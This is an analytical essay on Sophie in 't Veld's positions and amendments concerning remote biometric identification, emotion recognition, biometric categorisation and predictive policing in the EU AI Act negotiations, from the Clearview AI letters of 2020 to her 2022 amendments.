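# Sophie in 't Veld's positions on remote biometric identification in the EU AI Act

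## What was at issue in the AI Act, and what part did in 't Veld play?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose, bans a few and attaches requirements to others. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and one of the hardest disputes in the negotiations that followed was whether, and on what conditions, the police may pick people out of a crowd by their faces. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal who sat in the European Parliament from 2004 to 2024, wanted to restrict this. She did not lead the negotiations, and contributed mostly through a set of amendments in June 2022, which followed some earlier work on police use of facial recognition.

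### The practices in dispute

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a reference database. The Commission's proposal distinguished between real-time and "post" RBI. Real-time RBI happens live or almost live, as when cameras in a railway station check every passing face against a police watch list. Post RBI uses existing footage or pictures, as when an investigator takes stills from last week's demonstration and searches a database for the names. The proposal also prevents an obvious evasion, because a minor delay does not turn a live system into a "post" one. *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page from Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records, reproduces this wording.

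Emotion recognition is AI that infers a person's feelings, state of mind or intentions from biometric data. For example, the EU-funded project iBorderCtrl tested a "smart lie-detection system" in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, in which software analysed 38 "microgestures" during automated webcam interviews with travellers. Biometric categorisation uses biometric data to assign people to groups, such as sex, ethnicity or political orientation. A billboard camera that infers the sex of passers-by is one example. Predictive policing uses AI to estimate who is likely to offend, or where or when an offence will occur, for instance by scoring people on their past arrests.

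### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission*). The proposal would have banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement. This list comes from *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's presentation to the member states.

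The ban covered police use of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the Commission argued that live identification can affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and deter people from assembling. It added that because the effect is immediate, there is little opportunity to check or correct a mistake. Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows these recitals with in 't Veld's changes. In a legal analysis of the draft Act, Ni Loideain (2021) also saw interference with private life and freedom of expression, as well as with equality.

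The Commission then allowed three exceptions, where it judged that a substantial public interest outweighed these risks:

- the search for potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- imminent threats to people's life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of perpetrators or suspects of listed offences, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least three years.

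The exception for suspects is the widest. It uses the European arrest warrant's list of 32 offences, which range from terrorism and murder to fraud and product piracy. The Commission acknowledged that live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" across that list.

Each use had to be limited in time and place and authorised by a judge or an independent administrative authority. The police had to get this authorisation beforehand unless the case was so urgent that doing so was objectively impossible. In such cases they could start without it, but had to keep the use to the absolute minimum, apply as soon as possible and explain why they had not applied earlier.

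Under the proposal, each exception applied only if a member state provided for it in its own law, and a state could choose all, some or none. A country that passed no such law would therefore have had a complete ban on live identification by its police, while a neighbouring country could have permitted it in all three situations.

The ban did not cover post RBI. The Commission classed it as high-risk, so the police could use it if the system met the Act's requirements, including logging and human oversight. The difference in treatment rests largely on the argument from immediacy, which addresses only part of the problem. Recorded footage gives an investigator time to check a match, but a person who stays away from a demonstration for fear of being identified has little reason to care whether the police identify her that afternoon or the following week.

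The proposal also classified police tools that assess or profile individuals to predict offending as only high-risk. According to the text circulated by the Council of the EU, it mainly required that people be aware when they were exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems. It classified lie detectors and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk.

The ban did not cover private companies, or public bodies acting for purposes other than law enforcement. Existing data protection law still governed them. According to *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), a compilation of the facial recognition provisions, the Commission meant the Act to complement the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive, which sets the EU's data protection rules for the police.

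### From proposal to law

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member state governments, each had to settle a position on the proposal before they could negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues. In Parliament, the civil liberties committee (LIBE) and the internal market committee (IMCO) led jointly. The European Parliament (2023) published the amendments that made up its position. The main dates are these:

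| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 |
| In 't Veld's amendments in LIBE and IMCO | 13 June 2022 |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 |
| LIBE and IMCO vote | 11 May 2023 |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 |
| Political agreement in trilogue | 9 December 2023 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 |
| Council's final vote | 21 May 2024 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 12 July 2024 |
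| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 |

### In 't Veld's role

In 't Veld belonged to Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group in Parliament, throughout the negotiations, but her national party changed. Her official European Parliament profile, *Sophia IN 'T VELD*, lists her as representing the Dutch party D66 until 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament adopted its position on the Act. She announced her move to the pan-European party Volt on 16 June, but the profile lists her as an independent until May 2024, including at the time of the final vote, and as a Volt member only after that.

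In 't Veld was a full member of LIBE and, as Renew's coordinator there in 2020, organised the group's work in the committee. From September 2020 to March 2022 she was also a substitute on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence. None of these posts put her in charge of the AI Act. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position on a file and negotiates on its behalf, while shadow rapporteurs follow the file for the political groups. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, was co-rapporteur for LIBE, and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, was the group's shadow rapporteur. In 't Veld's own large surveillance file at the time was the inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. She sat on the committee of inquiry from March 2022 and was its rapporteur.

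Parltrack records several of in 't Veld's amendments to the Act under Hahn's name too, including one to prohibit systems that predict whether a person will offend. So on these points she agreed with Hahn, who handled the file for their group. The amendments are good evidence of what in 't Veld was willing to sign, but much weaker evidence of who drafted the wording.

### The Clearview AI letters of 2020

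In 't Veld's position on facial recognition predates the Act. On 18 January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies worldwide were using Clearview AI, an app with a database of over three billion pictures taken from social media and other sources. The user uploads a photograph of a person and receives links to public pictures of them.

Renew members wrote to the Commission and to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate. They asked whether any police or intelligence service in the EU used Clearview, whether such use was compatible with EU law, and whether the two institutions would issue a recommendation on it. Renew Europe (2021) announced the letters in a press release that first appeared on 22 January 2020, though the group's website now dates it to February 2021.

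In 't Veld, speaking as LIBE coordinator, welcomed the "reflection pause" on facial recognition that the Commission was then considering. She called Clearview "far-reaching and invasive" and said that police and intelligence use of such technologies "must be very carefully scrutinised". She requested clarification and guidance. Her German colleague Moritz Körner went further in the same release, saying that European police forces' use of indiscriminate facial recognition "must be prevented".

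The EDPB (2020) replied on 10 June 2020 to in 't Veld, Körner and six other members about police use of Clearview. Its only evidence that European police used the app came from media reports and one member state where police had acknowledged limited use. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, has a basis in law and comes with appropriate safeguards. That can allow them to compare a photograph with an official database. The Board considered Clearview "fundamentally different" because the police would be sharing personal data with a private company outside the EU and matching it against a mass of pictures gathered indiscriminately.

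The Board doubted that any EU or national law provided a basis for this. It thought such a database would probably fail the strict necessity test, and noted that sending data to the United States would have to meet separate conditions. It concluded that police use of Clearview would "likely not be consistent with the EU data protection regime". The opinion was preliminary and not binding, and enforcement remained with the national authorities. The Board said much less about intelligence services, since national security falls only partly within EU law.

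Another passage in the reply mattered more for the later legislation. The Board wrote that facial recognition "calls for political choices to be made" about the role that a democratic society is ready to give it. Existing law might deal with Clearview, but it could not settle which uses of the technology should be acceptable.

Clearview also shows why the distinction between live and later identification matters. Its users start with a picture they already have, so the service is closer to post RBI than to real-time RBI, and the ban the Commission proposed in 2021 would not have covered it.

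### The resolution and letters of 2021

In 't Veld next tabled amendments to a report on AI in criminal matters by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat. Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2020/2016(INI)* gives no dates for them, but they fall between the Board's letter of June 2020, which one of them quotes, and LIBE's vote on the report on 29 June 2021.

The draft report already called for a moratorium on police facial recognition. In 't Veld's amendment made the moratorium harder to lift. It could end only once the law provided strict safeguards against misuse and strict democratic control, and empirical evidence showed that the technology was necessary and proportionate. In other amendments she opposed predictive policing based on past behaviour or group membership, and asked the Commission to ban police use of private facial recognition databases. The proposed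 ban went well beyond her January 2020 request for guidance on Clearview.

LIBE adopted the report by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. In plenary, some members of the centre-right European People's Party tried to remove the call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. They were defeated on 5 October 2021, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*.

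On 6 October 2021, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to the summary on Parltrack, Parliament called for a ban on private facial recognition databases, as in 't Veld had asked, and for a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime. The resolution did not bind the Commission, but it put a majority of Parliament on record against biometric mass surveillance eight months before members tabled their amendments to the AI Act. The published totals do not show how in 't Veld voted, and her amendments to the report do not prove that she supported the final text.

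It is also unclear whether in 't Veld signed one of that spring's open letters, in which 116 MEPs urged the Commission to consider banning applications of AI that are incompatible with fundamental rights. The letter is dated 8 March 2021 in eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), an announcement by a network of digital rights organisations, names the five members who led the initiative, and in 't Veld is not one of them.

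A letter of 15 April was more specific. Forty members, responding to a leaked draft of the Act, demanded a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces and warned that the draft might create a legal basis for practices that were then unlawful. In 't Veld is not among the signatories, although Körner, Hahn and several other Renew members are. On 16 April, 35 members, some of whom had also signed the first letter, wrote against uses of AI that harm minorities. Reclaim Your Face's *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), a campaign article on both letters, does not list the signatories, so whether she signed the second is unknown. A missing signature is weak evidence of a member's views, since members decline to sign letters for many reasons.

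Between January 2020 and June 2022, in 't Veld moved from calling for scrutiny to supporting a conditional moratorium, and then to proposing a ban on RBI in public spaces that omitted the Commission's three exceptions. Timing explains part of this change, since in January 2020 there was no bill to amend and the news about Clearview was four days old. The shift from moratorium to ban is harder to explain this way, because the moratorium left open the possibility that police facial recognition might one day become acceptable, given the right safeguards and enough evidence, and the ban she tabled in 2022 did not. She is not known to have explained the change publicly.

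## What did she propose on identifying people in public spaces?

In June 2022, in 't Veld tabled amendment 1235, which would have banned the automated recognition of faces and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose. It was among the amendments that LIBE and IMCO debated on 30 June 2022, which numbered roughly 3,000 according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights*.

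Parltrack lists 97 amendments under her name, of which 36 concern remote biometric identification or the databases it relies on. The other 61 range from a ban on scanning private messages to a yearly review of the list of high-risk systems.

### Who signed the amendments

The figure of 36 overstates her contribution because it includes 16 pairs of amendments with the same content. Two overlapping groups of Renew members, one headed by Hahn and the other by Tudorache, tabled them separately, and in 't Veld signed both versions. The signatures appear in the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), dated 8 May, for the committee vote.

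| Amendments | Proposed change | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 1235 | Ban automated recognition of human features in public spaces | In 't Veld, Šimečka, Thun und Hohenstein |
| 1061 | Redefine RBI by what a system can do | In 't Veld, Šimečka, Thun und Hohenstein |
| 1287 | Ban untargeted scraping for biometric databases | In 't Veld, Šimečka, Thun und Hohenstein |
| 1296 | Ban police use of private biometric databases | In 't Veld, Šimečka, Thun und Hohenstein |
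| 1253, 1254, 1260, 1263, 1273, 1274 | Delete the three police exceptions | Hahn's and Tudorache's groups, with in 't Veld |
| 1348, 1354, 1356–1359, 1361, 1362, 1364, 1367, 1375, 1376, 1381, 1387 | Delete the conditions on police use, the authorisation procedure and the national opt-in | Hahn's and Tudorache's groups, with in 't Veld |
| 450, 451 | Add a call for prohibition to recital 18 | Hahn's and Tudorache's groups, with in 't Veld |
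| 464, 467, 473, 477, 483, 486, 490, 494, 497, 499 | Delete recitals 19 to 23, which explain the exceptions | Hahn's and Tudorache's groups, with in 't Veld |

The best guide to in 't Veld's own position is the four amendments she signed with only two other Renew members, Michal Šimečka from Slovakia and Róża Thun und Hohenstein from Poland. Between 11 and 13 members signed each of the other amendments, including the two who handled the file. Her name comes first on the four amendments, but the three names are in alphabetical order, so this does not show that she took the lead.

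Šimečka was her most frequent co-signatory. Parltrack's *72 Amendments of Michal ŠIMEČKA related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes 51 of her 97 amendments, among them these four, but none of those deleting the police exceptions. This probably doesn't mean he wanted to keep the exceptions, since amendment 1235 would have made them pointless.

### What amendment 1235 would have banned

The Commission's ban covered only the use of real-time remote biometric identification by or for the police, with three exceptions. Amendment 1235 would instead ban placing on the market, putting into service or using "AI for an automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces" "for any purpose, including law enforcement".

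By removing the word "real-time", Amendment 1235 would have extended the ban to "post" remote biometric identification, which uses recorded footage. If the police filmed a demonstration and ran the recording through a face database a week later, the Commission's text would have classed the software as high-risk, while the amendment would have banned it.

The argument for going this far appears in *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data. The two bodies questioned why a delay should count in a system's favour when a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They also thought that identifying people after a political protest could strongly deter others from assembling.

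The wording is less clear on recordings than the three members presumably intended. Police might film people in a public square but run the identification software at headquarters, and the phrase "in publicly accessible spaces" could refer to where the filming happens or where the software runs. A court would probably have looked to the aim of the ban and held that it covered recordings.

"For any purpose" extends the ban to companies and public bodies other than the police. The ban in the Commission's text would not have applied to a supermarket that checked its customers' faces against a list of suspected shoplifters, though the supermarket would have had to comply with data protection law. The two data protection bodies saw no reason for this difference, because private security use threatens privacy in the same way as police use.

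A ban on "placing on the market" would have covered sellers, who could otherwise have supplied a system lawfully and left the buyer responsible for its use. A ban on "putting into service" would also have covered a police force that built its own. The Commission had already used the same wording for its three other prohibitions, and had limited only the ban on remote biometric identification to use. A European company could still have made such systems for export, because the wording concerns the EU market.

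The least conspicuous change may have the widest effect. The Commission's text is about identifying people, while amendment 1235 is about recognising "human features" and makes no exception for consent. Read literally, it could cover a traveller who unlocks her phone with her face on a station platform. Another Renew amendment, 1051, which Šimečka signed and in 't Veld did not, excluded checks of this kind from the definition of RBI. That would not have solved the problem, because amendment 1235 does not use the term RBI.

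### The source of the wording

Most of the wording of amendment 1235 comes from the joint opinion in which the EDPB and EDPS asked legislators to prohibit outright the use of AI for "an automated recognition of human features" in public spaces. The amendment repeats that phrase and the six examples that follow it, in the same order: faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes. Both texts then add other "biometric or behavioral signals", with the American spelling. Parltrack's version of the amendment also has a doubled "of" where the borrowed passage begins, which may be a copy-and-paste error.

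Amendment 1235 is broad partly because it borrowed wording from an opinion. In an opinion, a phrase like "human features" identifies a concern, and legislators can work out the limits later. The amendment turned the phrase into a prohibition without setting those limits, though its three signatories added references to sellers and law enforcement.

The two bodies also wanted to ban large-scale remote identification in online spaces, but amendment 1235 covers only publicly accessible spaces, which in the Commission's draft meant physical places.

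### From purpose to capability

Amendment 1061 rewrites the definition of a remote biometric identification (RBI) system. The Commission's definition covered systems "for the purpose of identifying" people at a distance by comparison with a reference database, where the user does not know beforehand whether the person will be present. The new text appears to cover any system "capable of" doing something similar, and it drops the condition about prior knowledge. The new text is a reconstruction, because Parltrack prints deleted and inserted words in a single run.

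The difference matters because a provider largely decides what its product is for. A company could market a camera system as a tool for counting visitors, although the same software could match their faces to a database. The company could argue that it was not selling RBI if the definition depended on the system's purpose, but that argument would fail if the definition depended on what the system could do. In 't Veld proposed the same change from purpose to capability for the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

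A capability test can also be too broad. Software that sorts holiday photographs by face may be able to pick out a stranger in a crowd, even if nobody has used it that way.

The new definition would have changed little in practice. It would not have affected amendment 1235, which does not use the term. It would have mattered mainly for the high-risk list, which would still have covered RBI outside public spaces, for example on closed business premises. But the entry in that list, which none of in 't Veld's amendments changed, covers systems "intended to be used" for RBI, so the test of purpose would still have applied.

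The new definition also seems to contain a slip, because "capable of" is apparently followed by "categorizing natural persons" instead of "identifying" them. Amendment 1047, which in 't Veld also signed, defines remote biometric categorisation separately, so it is hard to see why she would have wanted to merge identification and categorisation.

### Scraped and private databases

Two further amendments address services like Clearview AI, which in 't Veld had criticised in 2020. Amendment 1287 would have banned the creation or expansion of biometric databases through "untargeted scraping" of social media profiles, CCTV footage or similar sources. Amendment 1296 would have banned the use of private biometric databases for law enforcement, regardless of how their owners had compiled them.

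A ban on scraping and a ban on police use each cover a gap in the other. A scraping ban is hard to enforce against a company that collects its pictures outside the EU, and it does not deal with databases that already exist. A ban on police use works against foreign suppliers too, because it binds the customer. It would not stop private buyers, so stopping them would have depended on the scraping ban and amendment 1235.

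The ban on private databases could prevent investigators from identifying a child in an abuse image, since a private database might contain a match that no official one does. Amendment 1296 has no exception for such cases.

Others in the European Parliament shared both ideas. Parliament's voting list marks amendment 1296 as identical to one from the Left group, and treats proposals from the Social Democrats, the Left and the Greens as overlapping with amendment 1287. Parliament had also backed a ban on private databases in October 2021, as she had asked.

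### Removing the police exceptions

The deletions would have removed all three of the Commission's exceptions, along with the duty to weigh the harm on each side, the authorisation procedure and each member state's right to opt in, so the ban would have been the same across the EU.

These deletions had wide support. The voting list has ten identical amendments to delete the exception for victims, ten to delete the one for threats and twelve to delete the one for suspects. They came from the Left, the Greens, the Social Democrats, Renew and Jorge Buxadé Villalba of the Spanish right-wing party Vox.

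In 't Veld's deletion of the safeguards (the conditions, the authorisation procedure and the opt-in) made sense only together with a ban without exceptions. If Parliament had removed the safeguards but kept the Commission's ban and exceptions, the police could have used live identification in all three situations without asking a judge. Three Swedish members of the EPP, Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, tabled identical deletions, but their amendment 1230 also deleted the ban itself, so there would have been nothing to authorise.

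### The reasons for a ban without exceptions

In 't Veld signed amendments 450 and 451, which keep the Commission's concerns from recital 18 about constant surveillance, deterrence from assembly and the limited chance to correct mistakes. The amendments add that the use of remote biometric identification systems in public places "should therefore be prohibited".

The amended recital still deals only with real-time use, so it does not explain a ban on post RBI. The argument about correction does not apply to post RBI. The recital and amendment 1235 probably don't match because the recital came from Hahn's and Tudorache's groups, while the amendment came from the three members who wanted a broader ban.

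The case for exceptions came mainly from the EPP and the national governments. Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, who followed the file for the EPP, proposed to reword the exceptions for threats and suspects rather than delete them. The governments kept exceptions in the Council's position of December 2022. In June 2023, before the plenary vote, the EPP opposed the ban with what campaigners called "an aggressive last minute push" in an article on EUbusiness.

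The best example offered by supporters of remote biometric identification is a missing child. The police have a photograph, the first hours matter, and a camera at a railway station might be the quickest way to find the child. Recital 18's reasons against it are weak here, because searching a few stations for one afternoon is unlikely to keep people away from a demonstration, and an officer can correct a false match by walking over and looking.

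The joint opinion answers this better by pointing out that, to find one person, the system must process the faces of everyone who passes, and that people cannot easily know about it or exercise their rights. The EDPB and EDPS added that the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use. An exception meant for rare cases could then become permanent.

The argument is more convincing for some exceptions than for others. It works well for suspects, because the Commission's list of offences is so broad that a large city will always have people wanted for some of them. It works less well for attacks, where the police would have to show a specific, substantial and imminent threat. Missing children fall in between, because there is nearly always a missing child somewhere, but a judge could limit each search to one child, a few places and a short time. The argument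 therefore depends on judges rarely refusing requests, and the two bodies offered no evidence that refusals would be rare.

The harm from false matches also depends on who is being sought. If cameras check 100,000 passengers a day and wrongly match one in 10,000, they produce ten false alarms a day, whether or not the person sought ever passes. Ten short checks may be acceptable when the aim is to find a child, but it is much more serious for ten passengers to face armed officers who take them for terrorists.

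There is a strong case for deleting the exception for suspects, but a considerably weaker one for deleting the exception for missing children. Parliament's 2021 resolution made a similar distinction by exempting the identification of victims from its moratorium on police facial recognition. In 't Veld signed the proposal to delete all three exceptions, and she is not known to have publicly answered the argument about missing children.

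### How far she was from the rest of Renew

Hahn's and Tudorache's groups tabled their own rewrite of the ban in amendments 1233 and 1234. In 't Veld signed neither, although Thun und Hohenstein signed both as well as amendment 1235. The groups' ban probably covered only real-time use, since their recital does.

The voting order supports the view that her amendment was broader. Parliament's rules give priority to the amendment that departs furthest from the original text. Her amendment 1235 is third of 14 entries on the voting list for the opening words of the ban on remote biometric identification, behind only a Swedish deletion amendment and a proposal from the Left. The Greens' and Social Democrats' versions come after it, and the main rewrite from Renew, her group, is ninth. The order is only a rough ranking by officials, but it places in 't Veld well away from the centre of her group.

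It was not a D66 position either. Samira Rafaela, the party's other member of Parliament, signed amendment 1234 and a further version, 1239, but not 1235. Malik Azmani of the VVD, the other Dutch liberal party, signed the group's rewrite in amendment 1233 but none of the amendments deleting the exceptions.

In September 2022 the Renew group moved to support a ban. By then 21 of its members, about a fifth of the group, had signed an amendment deleting the exception for missing children, including both of its negotiators on the file. The group was following those negotiators, and nothing on record suggests that in 't Veld caused the change. The change did not settle whether RBI could be used on recordings. Parliament's June 2023 position still allowed this "post" RBI for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

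## What did she propose on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing?

In 't Veld proposed bans on most emotion recognition, on software that infers hidden traits from people's bodies or behaviour, and on software that predicts who will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction repeats word for word one that Parliament's two rapporteurs had proposed about eight weeks earlier. The other bans go well beyond the rapporteurs' draft. According to the European Parliament's voting list, she tabled them with Šimečka and, in most cases, Thun und Hohenstein, so they are better evidence of her own position.

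The rapporteurs, Tudorache and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, published their draft on 20 April 2022. *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) proposed no ban on emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. They explained that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree", so the omission doesn't show that both opposed such bans.

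### Emotion recognition

While the Commission would mainly have required that people know about emotion recognition, amendment 1299, as Parltrack records it, would have banned the sale and use of all emotion recognition systems except those for "health purposes". These would have been high-risk, limited to their intended purpose and subject to five conditions:

- strict testing for scientific and clinical validity;
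- clear advice to buyers and users about limitations and risks;
- participation in the development by the groups meant to benefit and by experts in fundamental rights;
- respect for the rights of everyone likely to be affected;
- an opinion from the Health Security Committee and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

The Health Security Committee is an odd choice, because its main job is to coordinate governments' responses to cross-border threats such as epidemics.

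The amendment gives no reason for the ban. Its conditions suggest that in 't Veld doubted whether the technology works, but that can't fully explain a general ban, because she could have demanded the same proof of validity from employers and call centres. The ban makes more sense if accurate systems are also a problem. An employer who could reliably tell which employees were bored or thinking of leaving would have considerable power over them.

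Amendment 1033 widened the definition of emotion recognition. The Commission's version covered emotions and intentions, and In 't Veld added thoughts and states of mind, with "deception", "trustworthiness" and "trustfulness" as examples.

Her definition was narrower than the rapporteurs' in one respect. They had added "biometrics-based data", such as facial expressions or pulse, whether or not the data could identify anyone. She kept the Commission's term "biometric data", which covers only data that allow or confirm a person's identification. Her ban might therefore not have covered a wristband that infers stress from the wearer's pulse.

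Amendment 1311 would have banned police use of AI "as polygraphs and similar tools" or to detect a person's emotional state. It would have closed that gap in the general ban for the police, because it doesn't depend on the definition of emotion recognition or on the type of data. It also has no health exception.

Amendment 1313, on migration, asylum and border control, would have banned authorities from using AI to profile people entering the EU or to assess whether they pose a security, health or irregular immigration risk. The only exception was for identifying someone's care and support needs. The amendment would have outlawed the iBorderCtrl lie detector and software that scores visa applicants on how likely they are to overstay.

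A lie detector is a poor tool for screening travellers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 travellers lie about something important, and the software judges both liars and honest people correctly 90% of the time. It would flag 90 liars and 9,990 honest travellers, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be lying.

The ban on border profiling also depended on In 't Veld's amendment 2945. The Commission had exempted AI in the EU's large migration and security databases from the whole Act if it was in service before a cut-off date. In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement on the rapporteurs' draft, campaigners objected that these databases affect almost all non-EU nationals. Her amendment appears to replace the exemption with a two-year transitional period.

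The most serious problem with her general ban is that it exempts only health uses. A camera that warns drivers when their attention wanders infers a state of mind, but for safety rather than health. An app that tells blind people whether those around them look amused or annoyed might not count as a health product either. Exceptions for safety and accessibility would have allowed both while still banning emotion recognition by employers and the police.

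### Biometric categorisation

The Commission's definition of biometric categorisation put hair colour and political orientation in the same list. Amendment 1317 treated the two very differently. It would have banned AI that uses physiological, behavioural or biometric data to infer a trait if any one of the following is true:

- the data do not solely determine the trait;
- the trait is not externally observable;
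- the trait is too complex for data to capture fully.

The amendment's examples are gender, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, and political or sexual orientation. It also refers to the other grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Suppose a recruitment agency runs software on recorded job interviews. Under amendment 1317, the software could record that a candidate has brown hair or wears glasses, because anyone watching can see that. It could not infer her sexual orientation or which party she votes for. Nor could it infer her ethnic origin from her face, even if most viewers would make the same guess, because the amendment lists ethnic origin as something such data cannot determine. It also could not score her conscientiousness, because nobody can observe that trait directly.

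Age is a harder case because people can often estimate it by looking. But a face does not determine a date of birth, and Article 21 lists age, so the ban would probably have covered age estimates, including those that shops or websites use to keep children away from alcohol or pornography.

In 't Veld gave no reason for this ban in her amendments, but campaigners had argued for such a ban. The joint statement published by Fair Trials called for a ban on "AI physiognomy", meaning software that claims to read personality, character or beliefs from the body. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights organisation Access Now, called systems that claim to predict sexual or political orientation from faces "utterly indefensible" in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, its press release on the rapporteurs' draft.

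There is good reason to ban such inferences outright instead of only punishing employers who misuse them. Discrimination is already illegal, but a rejected candidate will rarely learn that software has classified her, and she cannot easily challenge a decision whose basis she doesn't know.

A more serious problem is that the wording could cover medical software. Software that detects an irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram, for example, uses physiological data to infer something that is not externally observable. Amendment 1317 has no health exception, and the one in amendment 1299 covers only emotion recognition. A court might decide that a heart condition is not the kind of "attribute" the ban was about, since the examples all concern discrimination. But Article 21 also lists disability and genetic features, which bring the ban close to ordinary diagnosis, a result In 't Veld can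 hardly have intended.

Her changes to the definitions would have had less effect, because the ban does not use the defined terms. Amendment 1046 extended the definition of biometric categorisation to systems that use other physical, physiological or behavioural data. This would mainly have widened the duty to make people aware of such systems. Amendment 1047, from Tudorache's group, defined "remote" biometric categorisation as categorising people at a distance, but none of in 't Veld's other amendments uses the term.

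### Predictive policing

The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, proposed to ban both kinds of predictive policing on the Commission's high-risk list: assessing a person's risk of offending, and predicting crimes from profiles, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. In 't Veld's amendment 1223 supported this ban with the same text, and the voting list marks the two as identical. Twelve Renew members signed amendment 1223, with Hahn first and Tudorache among them. In 't Veld had already opposed predictive policing in her amendments to the Vitanov report.

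Predictive policing is the only one of the three practices for which her amendments give a reason. Amendment 443, also identical to the rapporteurs' text, states that such systems pose a particular risk of discrimination and violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence. If the police stop a man because software gives him a high score, they treat him as a suspect for something he has not done. He cannot clear himself because there is no act to disprove. The score may also be based largely on what other people with similar records did.

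The argument is weaker for people whom a court has already convicted. A parole board has to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, with or without software, and its members may be as biased as the software. Domestic violence is a harder case still, because police who cannot protect every victim at once must judge which partners are most likely to attack again, and the ban would have prevented them from using AI to do so. Supporters could reply that arrest records reflect past policing as well as past crime, so the software may repeat old bias while appearing neutral. That is a good reason not to draw up lists of people to stop and search, which the police don't need, but it is less convincing where somebody has to make a prediction anyway.

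The recital mentions only law enforcement, but the ban also covers anyone else who sells or uses such a system. Read literally, the ban could have covered a bank that profiles its customers' spending to detect card fraud.

The ban probably didn't cover forecasts based only on places, because software that predicts burglaries from the times and locations of earlier ones doesn't assess any person. Campaigners reached the same conclusion in their joint statement, and Access Now called the ban "partial" because it omitted predictions about locations and groups. The criticism is only partly right about groups, since the text covers predictions based on the traits or past criminal behaviour of "groups of natural persons". A map based on the addresses of known offenders would therefore probably have been illegal, even if it showed only streets.

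The campaigners considered forecasts about places equally harmful. Police record more offences in districts they patrol heavily, so the software sends more patrols there, and these record still more offences. Discrimination is as much a concern here as with individual scores, although the presumption of innocence is less directly at stake because no particular person is accused. These forecasts would probably also have fallen outside the high-risk list, because the Commission's entries on crime prediction and crime analytics concern natural persons. None of in 't Veld's amendments filled this gap.

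In migration policy, by contrast, she did address forecasts that are not about individuals. Amendment 3218 would have classified AI used to predict migration trends and border crossings as high-risk. The campaigners had gone further and called for a ban on predictive systems used to "interdict, curtail and prevent migration".

### From high-risk to prohibited

In 't Veld proposed moving four of the Commission's high-risk entries to the prohibited list, which would have banned such systems even with testing and human oversight. The entries had to come off the high-risk list because a supplier could otherwise have argued that the law still allowed its product.

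| Entry deleted from the high-risk list | Deletion | Ban that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Police lie detectors and emotion detection | 3158 | 1311 |
| Police prediction of crimes from profiles, traits or past behaviour | 3177 | 1223 |
| Lie detectors and emotion detection in migration and border control | 3190 | 1299 and 1313 |
| Assessing the risk posed by people entering the EU | 3199 | 1313 |

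She did the same with software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

In 't Veld's amendments did not fully move predictive policing from the high-risk list to the prohibited list. The rapporteurs deleted a further high-risk entry, on police assessments of a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim of crime. She did not, so assessments of offenders remained on both lists. This may have been an oversight, but it had the advantage of keeping tools that assess only the risk of becoming a victim on the high-risk list. The rapporteurs' deletion would have removed those tools from the list without banning them.

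### Screening candidates for office

Amendment 3234 would have added AI to the high-risk list if "electoral constituencies" used it to protect democracy by predicting the risk that a candidate for office is "homophobic, sexist, dictatorial, kleptocratic and/or having other toxic personality traits". It mentions heads of government in particular.

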